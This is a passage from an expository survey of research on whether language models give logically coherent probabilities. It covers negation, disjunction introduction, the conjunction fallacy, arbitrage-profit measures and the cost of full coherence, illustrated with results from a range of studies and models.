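| A disjunction equals the sum of its parts | d(X) = s(Y) + s(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 |
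| Two wordings of one claim agree | n(X) = d(X) | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| A label is no more probable than a claim it entails | s(Y) ≤ d(X) and s(Y) ≤ n(X) | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers agree | s(X) = c(X) | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The first row is negation complementarity. Exactly one label applies, so "either Y or Z" can replace "not X", which gives the second and fifth rows. The fourth row holds only because the labels exclude each other, so there is no overlap to subtract. The sixth row is monotonicity. Its first half is disjunction introduction in numerical form, since "the label is Y" entails "the label is either Y or Z". All of these checks can be done without knowing the correct label.

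### Where the negation breaches come from

When Qwen stated its probabilities in writing, its mean breach of negation complementarity fell to 0.122, still about twice Jev's. The gap between Jev and Qwen's probability-of-"yes" readout remained on 253 pairs where the two gave similar probabilities to "the label is X", with breaches of 0.028 and 0.257, so it isn't explained by Jev being more certain. It also remained when double negatives such as "the label is not contradiction" were excluded, with Jev's breach at 0.057 and Qwen's rising to 0.385.

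Because exactly one of three labels applies, any coherent set of answers must average 1/3 for the single labels and 2/3 for both ways of excluding one. Li and colleagues measured how far the averages departed from these values, which gives the following:

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 |
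| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 |

Jev's average probability for negated statements is almost right. The probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation sum to more than one mainly because it assigns too much to the plain statement. Qwen assigns too little probability to all the statements, and even less to "either Y or Z" than to "not X". The word "not" is therefore not the main problem for either model, although a test of negation alone would have suggested that it was.

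Jev's breaches were also larger when it was less certain. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for the plain statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Answers near 0 or 1 leave less room for error, but a smaller difference remained on a scale that corrects for this. The higher average is the relevant one for an unsettled claim such as the World Cup forecast. Qwen's breaches were large at every level of confidence.

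### Rejecting both a claim and its negation

If a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes" and one below 0.5 as "no", the two answers in each of the 480 pairs should differ. Sometimes they didn't:

| Answers to a statement and its negation | Jev | Qwen, probability of "yes" | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| No to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Going by its probabilities of "yes", Qwen therefore rejects both A and "not A" in 196 pairs, or 41 per cent. Whether this is a rejection of excluded middle, as it appears to be, depends on what "no" means.

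If "no" asserts that a claim is false, a model that answers "no" to both "A" and "not A" has asserted "not A" and "not not A", which contradict each other. In classical logic, asserting both is also equivalent to denying "A or not A", so the two answers violate both non-contradiction and excluded middle.

Answering "no" to both A and "not A" is incoherent here even if "no" means only that the model does not accept the statement. The threshold for belief is 0.5, and coherent credences in A and "not A" cannot both be below 0.5. Under a high threshold, a model could accept neither and still be certain of "A or not A".

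For the label "entailment", Qwen gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". The probability of a disjunction can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of its parts, so "the label is entailment or it is not" should get at most 0.53. If asked about the disjunction, Qwen could respect excluded middle by giving it 1 or additivity by giving it 0.53, but it could not do both. Li and colleagues did not ask this question, so their results don't show which Qwen would do.

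Field's view of vague claims probably does not justify Qwen's low numbers. He recommends low credences in both A and "not A" when there is no fact of the matter, whereas the questions stipulate that one label applies. Although Qwen's breaches were larger on items where human annotators disagreed more (a correlation of 0.45), its mean breach was still 0.272 where it was most confident. If the low numbers reflected a settled opinion that the items have no answer, the probabilities Qwen wrote out would likely also total less than 1, but their totals averaged 1.054.

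Rejecting both a sentence and its negation can be right for some ordinary sentences. If half the lights in a house are on, "The lights are on" and "The lights are not on" both sound wrong. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on plural sentences, allowing the answers "true", "false" and "neither". Under the basic prompt, the models withheld "true" from both sentences in 61 to 97 per cent of cases. They rarely answered "neither" to both. Gemma 2 9B did so most often, in 15 per cent of cases. Most models more often answered "false" to both.

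With another prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered "false" to both sentences 99 per cent of the time, up from 54, and Yi-1.5 9B answered "neither" to both 56 per cent of the time, up from 1. Small models can evidently reject both sentences without consistently classifying them as false or as merely not true.

### Asking about "A or not A" itself

Few studies appear to have directly tested sentences of the form "A or not A". The clearest example is a small control experiment in Mason's *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026), whose main study repeated the three-score experiment of Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache. Mason asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick to score the truth, indeterminacy and falsity of "It is raining or it is not raining", "2+2=4" and "All bachelors are unmarried". Each model scored each sentence three times.

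Mean indeterminacy for the three sentences was 0.031, compared with 0.739 for the paradoxes, forecasts and other difficult statements in the main study. The models therefore treated excluded middle as nearly certain, at least in this instance. Indeterminacy was slightly higher for the sentence about rain than for the sum. Claude never gave any of the three a truth score of 1, although the axioms of probability would require that score if it were a probability.

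The prompt probably encouraged that last result, because it required the models to name at least one thing they could not evaluate and to be honest about limits. For the certain sentences, they gave minor reservations such as the ambiguity of language. Someone who thinks vague claims have no truth value could also justify a small reservation about rain, since drizzle is a borderline case.

"It is raining or it is not raining" is also a textbook example, so a model may recognise the sentence without applying a rule. Mason did not ask for separate scores for "It is raining" and "It is not raining", so we can't tell whether a model that accepts the disjunction also gives the two halves probabilities that sum to one. A better test would take an undecided claim, such as the World Cup forecast, and use the same readout to get probabilities for A, "not A" and "A or not A".

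### Earlier tests of negation

Older models often completed a sentence in much the same way whether or not it contained "not". *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested the GPT-Neo and OPT families on factual sentences with and without negation, and their completions tended to be similar. Larger models in these families were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and the best GPT-Neo model on this test was the smallest, with 125 million parameters.

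Ghosh and colleagues (2025) extended such tests to fact-checking questions that contain "not", "and" and "or". Li and colleagues report that this work found frequent logical inconsistency. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Llama-2 70B, which answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

The albatross example is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks. In English, someone who thinks an albatross is an organism can ask "Is an albatross not an organism?" as a leading question, and "yes" then agrees with them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that negated questions can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, and uses forms such as "Is it false that …?" to avoid this. Li and colleagues chose "Is it true that the label is not X?" for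 the same reason, so their results are better evidence of incoherence than the albatross example.

Recent models handle a single "not" much better than earlier ones, but they still have trouble with nested negation, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) restated logical problems in equivalent ways and checked whether the answers stayed the same. Given no worked examples, GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86 per cent of the problems in propositional logic, but on only 50 per cent of those with nested negation. Explicit reasoning helped mainly with nested negation and with fallacies about "if", but introduced new failures with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"). The benchmark builds its problems from templates, so the rates may differ for natural text.

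### Probability judgements in older and newer models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama-2 on 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "cloudy" and "stormy". The others were mostly political or economic developments by 2025, such as Greece leaving the European Union. The researchers asked separately for the probabilities of A, B and combinations of the two, then combined the answers into eight sums that equal zero for any coherent set. Two of them are:

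P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∧ B) − P(A ∨ B) = 0

P(A) + P(B ∧ ¬A) − P(A ∨ B) = 0

The second identity guarantees disjunction introduction. The models' deviations from zero followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. The average is close to zero when a sum adds as many probabilities as it subtracts, as in the first identity. It is above zero when the sum adds one more than it subtracts, as in the second, and higher still when it adds two more. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would get averages of 0, 0.5 and 1 for these three kinds of sum. Larger models deviated less than smaller ones in the same family, but no model was fully coherent.

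Disjunction introduction can still hold when the second sum is positive. If a model gives 0.5 to A, 0.3 to "B and not A" and 0.6 to "A or B", the sum is 0.2 instead of zero, but the disjunction is still more probable than A. The model's error is giving the disjunction less than the sum of its parts. Jev makes the same kind of error with labels, giving "either Y or Z" 0.137 less on average than the sum of Y and Z.

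Newer models differ widely. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability,

P(A) = P(A given C) × P(C) + P(A given not C) × P(not C),

which works because "C or not C" covers every case. The most coherent model did about 4.5 times as well as the least coherent. The lasting breaches belonged to particular questions and had no relation to how long a model reasoned. They were also a sign that its answer was wrong.

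### GPT-5 and complementarity

Li and colleagues mention a finding that GPT-5 satisfies complementarity almost perfectly. It comes from *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), which repeated a survey on the 2020 US presidential election. Shortly before the vote, Huang and colleagues had asked American participants how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states and combinations of states. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same 78 questions in 553 sessions. In each session, they told it to answer as if the result were still unknown and as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one participant.

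When the probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state were added together, the total differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004 for GPT-5 and 0.248 for the human participants. For the four ways two states could go between the two candidates, the total differed from 1 by an average of about 0.001 for GPT-5 and 1.25 for the participants.

These figures are impressive, but they don't come from a test of negation, because no question contained "not". A Biden win served as the negation of a Trump win. That is reasonable in American elections, but the two claims are only contraries, because a third candidate could in theory win the state and make both false.

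The order of the questions also made the task easy. GPT-5's context included its seven most recent questions and answers, and the six questions about single states and candidates came first. Its answer about Trump's chances in Ohio was therefore still in context when it was asked about Biden's, so it could get a perfect total by subtracting from 100. Li and colleagues sent each question separately, which removes that possibility. The GPT-5 result shows that the model applies the rule that the two numbers should sum to 100 when the first is in its context. It is weak evidence that two separate conversations with GPT-5 would give complementary answers.

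### Why people resist "A, therefore A or B"

Disjunction introduction cannot lead from truth to falsehood, but according to *The elusive oddness of or-introduction*, people in traditional experiments endorsed it less than other valid inferences from one premise. Proponents of mental model theory, which holds that people reason by picturing possibilities, responded by revising the theory to make the inference invalid. The paper argues that this revision creates logical problems. It also reports an experiment that adds to earlier evidence that people readily accept the inference when the instructions are about probability.

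The paper's explanation is pragmatic, based on how people use sentences in conversation rather than on what the sentences mean. A listener who hears "A UEFA team won or it rained in Madrid" will assume that the speaker doesn't know which part is true, so the inference sounds odd even though it is valid. The oddness goes away when people reason from their own degrees of belief, because no speaker is withholding information.

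In *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024) used experiments with three open boxes and a closed "mystery box" that has the same contents as one of them. In one case, each open box contains only a yellow ball, and a child who knows the rule says, "The mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball." The mystery box must contain a yellow ball, so the sentence is true by disjunction introduction. But it suggests that a blue ball is possible, and people who draw that conclusion call the sentence "bad". People accept it more often when one of the open boxes contains both a yellow and a blue ball, because the mystery box could then contain a blue ball.

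Tsvilodub and colleagues described the boxes in text and compared the probabilities that language models gave to "good" and "bad". They focused on the five models that did best on control questions with clear answers. Even these were often unreliable on the controls, with accuracy ranging from 53 to 94 per cent, compared with 89 to 95 per cent for people. Across these and related experiments, GPT-3.5's responses accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in human acceptance rates and Llama-2 70B's for 66 per cent, but Mixtral's for only 18 per cent.

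All these models are old, but the result is relevant to testing newer ones. A model that has learned how people use "or" may give "A or B" a low number because the sentence is an odd thing to say. A tester who wants the probability should ask how likely it is that at least one of the two claims is true.

### Using the rule in a proof and giving a high enough number

Disjunction introduction derives "A or B" from A. A model can apply this rule in a formal proof without judging either A or B, because A is already given and the model only has to repeat it with "or B" attached. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, tested 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on artificial proofs that use six rules, including this one. They then trained six models with at most 355 million parameters on worked examples of all six rules. After training, these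 small models were much better at disjunction introduction and three other short rules, even without examples in the prompt. Longer arguments, such as proof by contradiction, required larger models.

Learning to write "A or B" after A is easy, and should be trivial for larger models, but researchers seldom test this inference, called disjunction introduction, on its own. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) asked 29 models whether given conclusions could be inferred from given premises. Their main list of inferences includes disjunctive syllogism but not disjunction introduction. Average scores on the uncontroversial items ranged from 45 per cent for a version of Code Llama to 89 per cent for the largest Llama 3.1, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

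Giving "A or B" a high enough probability is a different task. The model has to estimate how likely the disjunction is to be true, and its estimate must be at least as high as the one it gave for A, possibly in another conversation. Nothing in the question reminds the model of this rule.

In Imannezhad and colleagues' study, GPT-5 gave 18.7 per cent of disjunctions a lower probability than at least one of their parts. People did this in 57.5 per cent of cases. GPT-5 almost never put a disjunction below both parts, whereas people did so in about two fifths of their failures. The count includes shortfalls of a single percentage point, and GPT-5's average shortfall was small. In a follow-up about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, GPT-5's failure rate was 14.7 per cent, so it also makes this mistake about events whose outcomes nobody can look up.

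By the time GPT-5 reached most of the disjunctions, its context no longer included its answers about single states. This may be why it followed complementarity almost perfectly but disjunction introduction much less well. Imannezhad and colleagues did not vary how many earlier answers the context included, so this explanation is untested.

People also accept a rule but often break it when they give numbers. They readily agree to "A, therefore A or B" when the instructions are about probability, and in that task they see the premise and conclusion together. In the election survey they rated the claims one at a time, among dozens of others, and more than half of their ratings of disjunctions broke the rule.

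The monotonicity check of Li and colleagues is the nearest equivalent for Jev and Qwen. Jev failed 8.4 per cent of the checks and Qwen 14.5 per cent, counting only shortfalls above 0.05. These rates cover claims of the form "not X" as well as disjunctions. They make both models look better than they should, because a label with a probability near zero can hardly exceed another probability. A failure is therefore likely only for the most probable label, which appears in a third of the checks. If all the failures involved that label, the failure rates in those checks would be about 25 per cent for Jev and 44 per cent for Qwen.

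A model's internal activity may be more logically consistent than the numbers it writes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in Mistral-7B, probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions. But a probe can separate true disjunctions from false ones without always ranking "A or B" at least as high as A.

Drawing a conclusion from a disjunction is harder than inferring a disjunction, because the reasoner has to keep several possibilities open. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) tested this in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* with problems about relations in space and time. Models trained to reason at length generally beat ordinary ones when a single chain of relations gave the answer, but struggled when they had to combine several chains.

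### The conjunction fallacy

"A and B" entails A, so it can never be more probable than A. People often judge otherwise, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1983 example, participants read a description of Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist. They then judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller.

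If someone's credences respect complementarity, giving "A or B" less probability than A means giving a conjunction too much by the same amount. Suppose they have a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in "A or B". They must then give 0.4 to "not A" and 0.5 to "neither A nor B". But "neither A nor B" is the conjunction of "not A" and "not B", so it can't be more probable than "not A".

GPT-5's results fit this closely. It committed conjunction fallacies in 18.8 per cent of cases, almost exactly its rate for disjunction fallacies. Across the simulated participants, the two error rates had a correlation of 0.97. Among the real participants, who committed the conjunction fallacy in 58.5 per cent of cases, the correlation was only 0.03.

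Imannezhad and colleagues take the high correlation as a sign that a single mechanism produces both errors, and compare it with a model of judgement based on quantum probability. The survey's design suggests a simpler explanation. Each disjunction, such as "Trump wins Ohio or Biden wins Michigan", has a matching conjunction, "Biden wins Ohio and Trump wins Michigan", that is true when the disjunction is false. If GPT-5's probabilities for each such pair added up to nearly 100 per cent, as they did for single states, the two error rates would have to match. The researchers don't report those totals, but their data could show whether this explanation is correct.

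## Tests of consistency across many linked claims

A test of a single rule compares only a few credences at a time, and a set of credences can pass every such test and still be incoherent. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a European team winning the 2030 World Cup, 0.3 to a South American team, and 0.3 to a team from anywhere else. At most one of these outcomes can happen, so the probabilities of any two must add up to at most 1. Every pair passes this test, with totals of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. But all three add up to 1.2, which is incoherent because their total can't exceed 1 either.

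Kotawala (2026) gives a more extreme example from a system that combines several calls to a model. Exactly one of four outcomes must occur, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but the system gives them 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, a total of 2.50. Someone who saw only one of these numbers would have no reason to doubt it.

### Arbitrage profit

Andrews and Sarkar measure the incoherence of a whole set of credences by its arbitrage profit, the largest gain a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. A ticket that pays 1 counts as one unit, whatever its price. In the World Cup example, the bettor sells the model a third of a ticket on each outcome and collects 0.4 in total. At most one outcome can occur, so the bettor pays out at most 0.333 and gains at least 0.067.

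For any set of claims, the calculation has four steps:

1. List every possibility that the claims distinguish. Here there are four, because the tournament may also have no winner.
2. Choose a stake for each claim, positive for buying tickets and negative for selling them. The sizes of the stakes must add up to at most 1.
3. Work out the bettor's total gain or loss in each possibility.
4. Adjust the stakes until the worst of these totals is as high as possible.

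In symbols,

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ],

where bᵢ is the stake on claim i, pᵢ is the model's credence in it, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in possibility j and 0 if it is false. This is a linear program, so standard software can find the best stakes exactly.

The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest difference on any one claim. Lowering each of the three World Cup credences by 0.067 gives 0.533, 0.233 and 0.233, which add up to 1. If every change were smaller, the total would stay above 1.

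The guaranteed profit per unit staked cannot exceed d, the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent set. Bets at the coherent prices have an expected gain of zero. Changing each price by at most d changes the expected gain by at most d per unit staked, and a guaranteed gain can't be larger than an expected one. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that some set of bets always guarantees a profit of d per unit staked.

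By de Finetti's theorem, a profit of zero means that the credences are coherent, but only for the claims in the set. Adding claims can raise the profit but never lower it, so a model that scores zero on 14 claims may score higher on 30.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar used stock returns to build events whose logical relations nobody could dispute. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, but not the company's name. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. Single ranges and combinations of two or three make 14 events, and the researchers asked the model about each in a separate session.

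One especially incoherent set of answers gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to a return from −1 to 1. Any two of these answers are compatible, because the wider range is more probable than either part, as disjunction introduction requires, and the probabilities of the two parts add up to less than 1. But the parts cover the wider range without overlapping, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, not 0.7833.

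A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the wider range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the bettor's tickets pays what the bettor owes; otherwise, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 0.0111 either way, and no other bets on that set of answers guarantee more.

The mean profit across stock-days ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's figure means that at least one of its answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points, on average, to make the set coherent. GPT-OSS-120B would need an average change of only 0.2 points, although its profit reached at least 1 per cent on 6 of the 100 stock-days.

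Accuracy varied much less. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, which is unsurprising because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. The more coherent models were also generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. A coherence test can therefore distinguish models that an accuracy test on the same questions can't, and it doesn't require waiting for the outcomes.

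Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the mean profit for the next day's return. These questions are more like the World Cup forecast, since nobody can check the answers yet.

Most of the further experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, partly because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. The effects could differ for less coherent models.

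### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Incoherence rose when the events covered two stocks at once. The researchers asked about 14 events for each stock and about the 16 combinations of a range for one stock with a range for the other. Including the combinations raised the mean profit by 0.0024, but the comparison is not quite fair, because adding claims can never lower the profit.

Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight events, each made up of the four ranges for one stock and four combinations with the other. In the linked sets, the four combinations covered every way a single range could occur, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the dispersed sets, each combination belonged to a different range. Profits were higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar test with two days. The model answered each question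 separately, without information about which set it belonged to, so the links can't have affected its answers, and a test with few links misses some of the incoherence already in them.

Remarks irrelevant to the forecast also made the answers less coherent. The researchers added one of seven notes from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most notes raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one saying the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent.

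The gut-feeling result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The same note accompanied every question, so the user seemed to favour 70 per cent for both an event and its complement. A model that gave the user's opinion even a little weight would therefore become incoherent too. This does not explain why the profit also rose with the remark about coffee and with another, "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way."

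Relevant information did not always help. Adding a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but adding step-by-step forecasting instructions or a news headline about the company raised it considerably. Random variation between runs explains little of the incoherence, since 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

### Asking about everything at once

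When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, to about the size of the rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered the profit, but pairing events that were neither complements nor nested raised it. The profit apparently falls only when the prompt includes claims whose probabilities closely constrain each other.

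Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with ordinary forecasting questions. They built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, a regularly updated collection of questions about future events. Ten scenarios tested whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case add up to one, ten tested whether a claim is at least as probable as any claim that entails it, and ten tested whether equivalent claims get the same probability. In separate chats, the probabilities given by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B allowed Dutch books in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario for Gemma.

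Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting shared representation to draw on between chats, which fits both experiments. But as with GPT-5 in the election survey, a model that can see its earlier answers may get the next one by subtracting from them, so success within one dialogue is weak evidence of how it will do across separate chats.

### Direct answers and rebuilt answers

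A reasoner can answer a question directly or split it into cases and combine the results. In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tested whether the two routes lead to the same number. One item concerns an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on it, and one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, may be careful or careless. By the law of total probability, the correct answers fit together as follows:

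0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Here 0.258 is the probability that the *Gazette* is careful, and 0.114 is the probability of closure if it is. The next two numbers are the probability that the *Gazette* is careless and the probability of closure in that case, and 0.307 is the overall probability of closure. The model has to infer all of these from the sources' track records, and it answers each question in a separate call.

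The residual is the difference in log-odds between the model's direct answer and the one rebuilt from its other answers. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). On this scale, moving from 1 to 2 per cent is about as large a change as moving from 33 to 50 per cent. If a model answered 0.35 directly and its other answers combined to give 0.307, the residual would be about 0.20.

Potash separated noise from persistent incoherence by asking some of the questions in three wordings, so noise here includes the effect of rewording. The table gives the results, with an asterisk where the 95 per cent interval for the persistent part excludes zero:

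| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 1,100 |

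For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the mean gap is less than two percentage points. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's comes mostly from noise, while Gemini's persists. The persistent part is a root mean square, which gives large breaches extra weight. DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its mean residual because the model is almost exactly coherent on most questions but far from coherent on a few.

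The models had little trouble with synthetic questions that stated every probability, since these required only calculation. Residuals were largest when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "most sources are careful") and the target was a conjunction of several linked claims. On these questions the mean residual was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its rebuilt ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Most of the persistent incoherence varied from question to question, so a fixed correction would not remove it.

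In every model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a residual of at most 0.1, though GPT-6.1 Sol had only two answers above 0.5 and Opus only four. Part of this link is automatic, since the direct and rebuilt answers can't both be close to the truth when they are far apart. A large residual also doesn't show which of the two is more accurate. When they differed greatly, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of Gemini's cases but only 28 per cent of Haiku's.

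Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they differ from the others in many ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wordings that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every interval included zero. This evidence is limited because the noise estimates rest on 83 comparisons per model. It also covers only reasoning about one question at a time, so it is still unknown whether reasoning about several related questions together would help.

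### Consistency checks for forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier scored models on ten separate rules by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against their answers. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, generated logically related ones, and asked the models each question separately.

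Their profit comes from trading with a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. If p and q are the credences in A and "not A", the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057. Both pairs score 0.05 on Andrews and Sarkar's measure. The logarithmic version is stricter near certainty, which makes sense for rare events, since a 1 per cent chance and an 11 per cent chance call for very different precautions.

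OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed many of the checks:

| Rule | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same credence | 56% | 53% |
| A claim is no more probable than one it entails | 27% | 18% |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 23% |
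| "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 48% | 48% |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B and not A" | 60% | 63% |

The fifth rule's lower limit is disjunction introduction, and o1-mini broke the rule about twice as often as the matching rule for conjunctions. That rate also counts cases where the model gave "A or B" a higher probability than those of A and B added together, so it overstates how often the model rated "A or B" less likely than A.

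Paleka and colleagues hoped to use consistency to estimate forecasters' accuracy before outcomes are known. Across the forecasters they tested, the combined profit had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. Among the individual checks, the test of whether P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A ∧ B) had the strongest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The disjunction check was nearly useless for estimating accuracy, with correlations of 0.14 and −0.24. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so much of the link between consistency and accuracy may reflect that stronger models do better at everything.

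They also built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that asks a model several related questions and replaces its answers with the nearest consistent ones. It improved consistency on the rules it used, but not reliably on other rules, and it did not reliably improve accuracy. A few checks are easy to pass, since a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies the rules for negation and paraphrase, even though it gives three mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability of 1.5.

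*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models understand mutually exclusive and nested prediction markets, and describes this ability as largely mature. This finding does not contradict the failures above, because a model can understand how two markets are related and still assign them inconsistent probabilities in separate conversations.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31 per cent of the time. Common methods of improving calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right, left these violations unchanged. Better calibration need not improve coherence, which is the consistency of a model's answers with each other.

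Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. They had another model write related questions for each one, including its negation and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must occur. The probabilities for a claim and its negation should sum to 1, as should those for a set of alternatives. The mean squared deviation from 1 was 0.047 for the negations and 0.224 for the sets of alternatives, or typical misses of about 0.22 and 0.47, so access to current news evidently doesn't make separate answers consistent.

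The same study shows why moving to the nearest coherent set of credences is a limited remedy. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5 per cent. The nearest coherent credences are 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.040 to 0.025, in line with the accuracy argument for coherence. But the first forecast was correct before the change, so a user who needed only that number now has a worse one.

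In the test, moving to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also trained a second model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. This model improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and removed 82 to 90 per cent of the inconsistency, depending on the rule.

### The cost of full coherence

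The stock-return tests are feasible because they involve few possibilities. With four ranges of returns, there are 4 possibilities for one day, 256 for four days, and about a trillion for twenty. Full coherence covers every claim a believer could form from the basic ones, and it requires a credence of exactly 1 in every tautology, however long. Philosophers call this ideal "logical omniscience".

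Dragonevskiy notes, drawing on earlier work in computer science, that deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody has found a method that quickly solves every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding one for any NP-complete problem would provide one for all of them.

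If credences in n claims are coherent, they can be produced by a probability distribution that gives non-zero weight to at most n + 1 possibilities, and anyone given that distribution can quickly confirm that the credences are coherent. Finding such a distribution may be hard, however. Suppose someone gives a credence of 1 to each of several complicated claims. These credences are coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together, so a quick test of coherence would also be a quick test of whether any given list of claims is consistent, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

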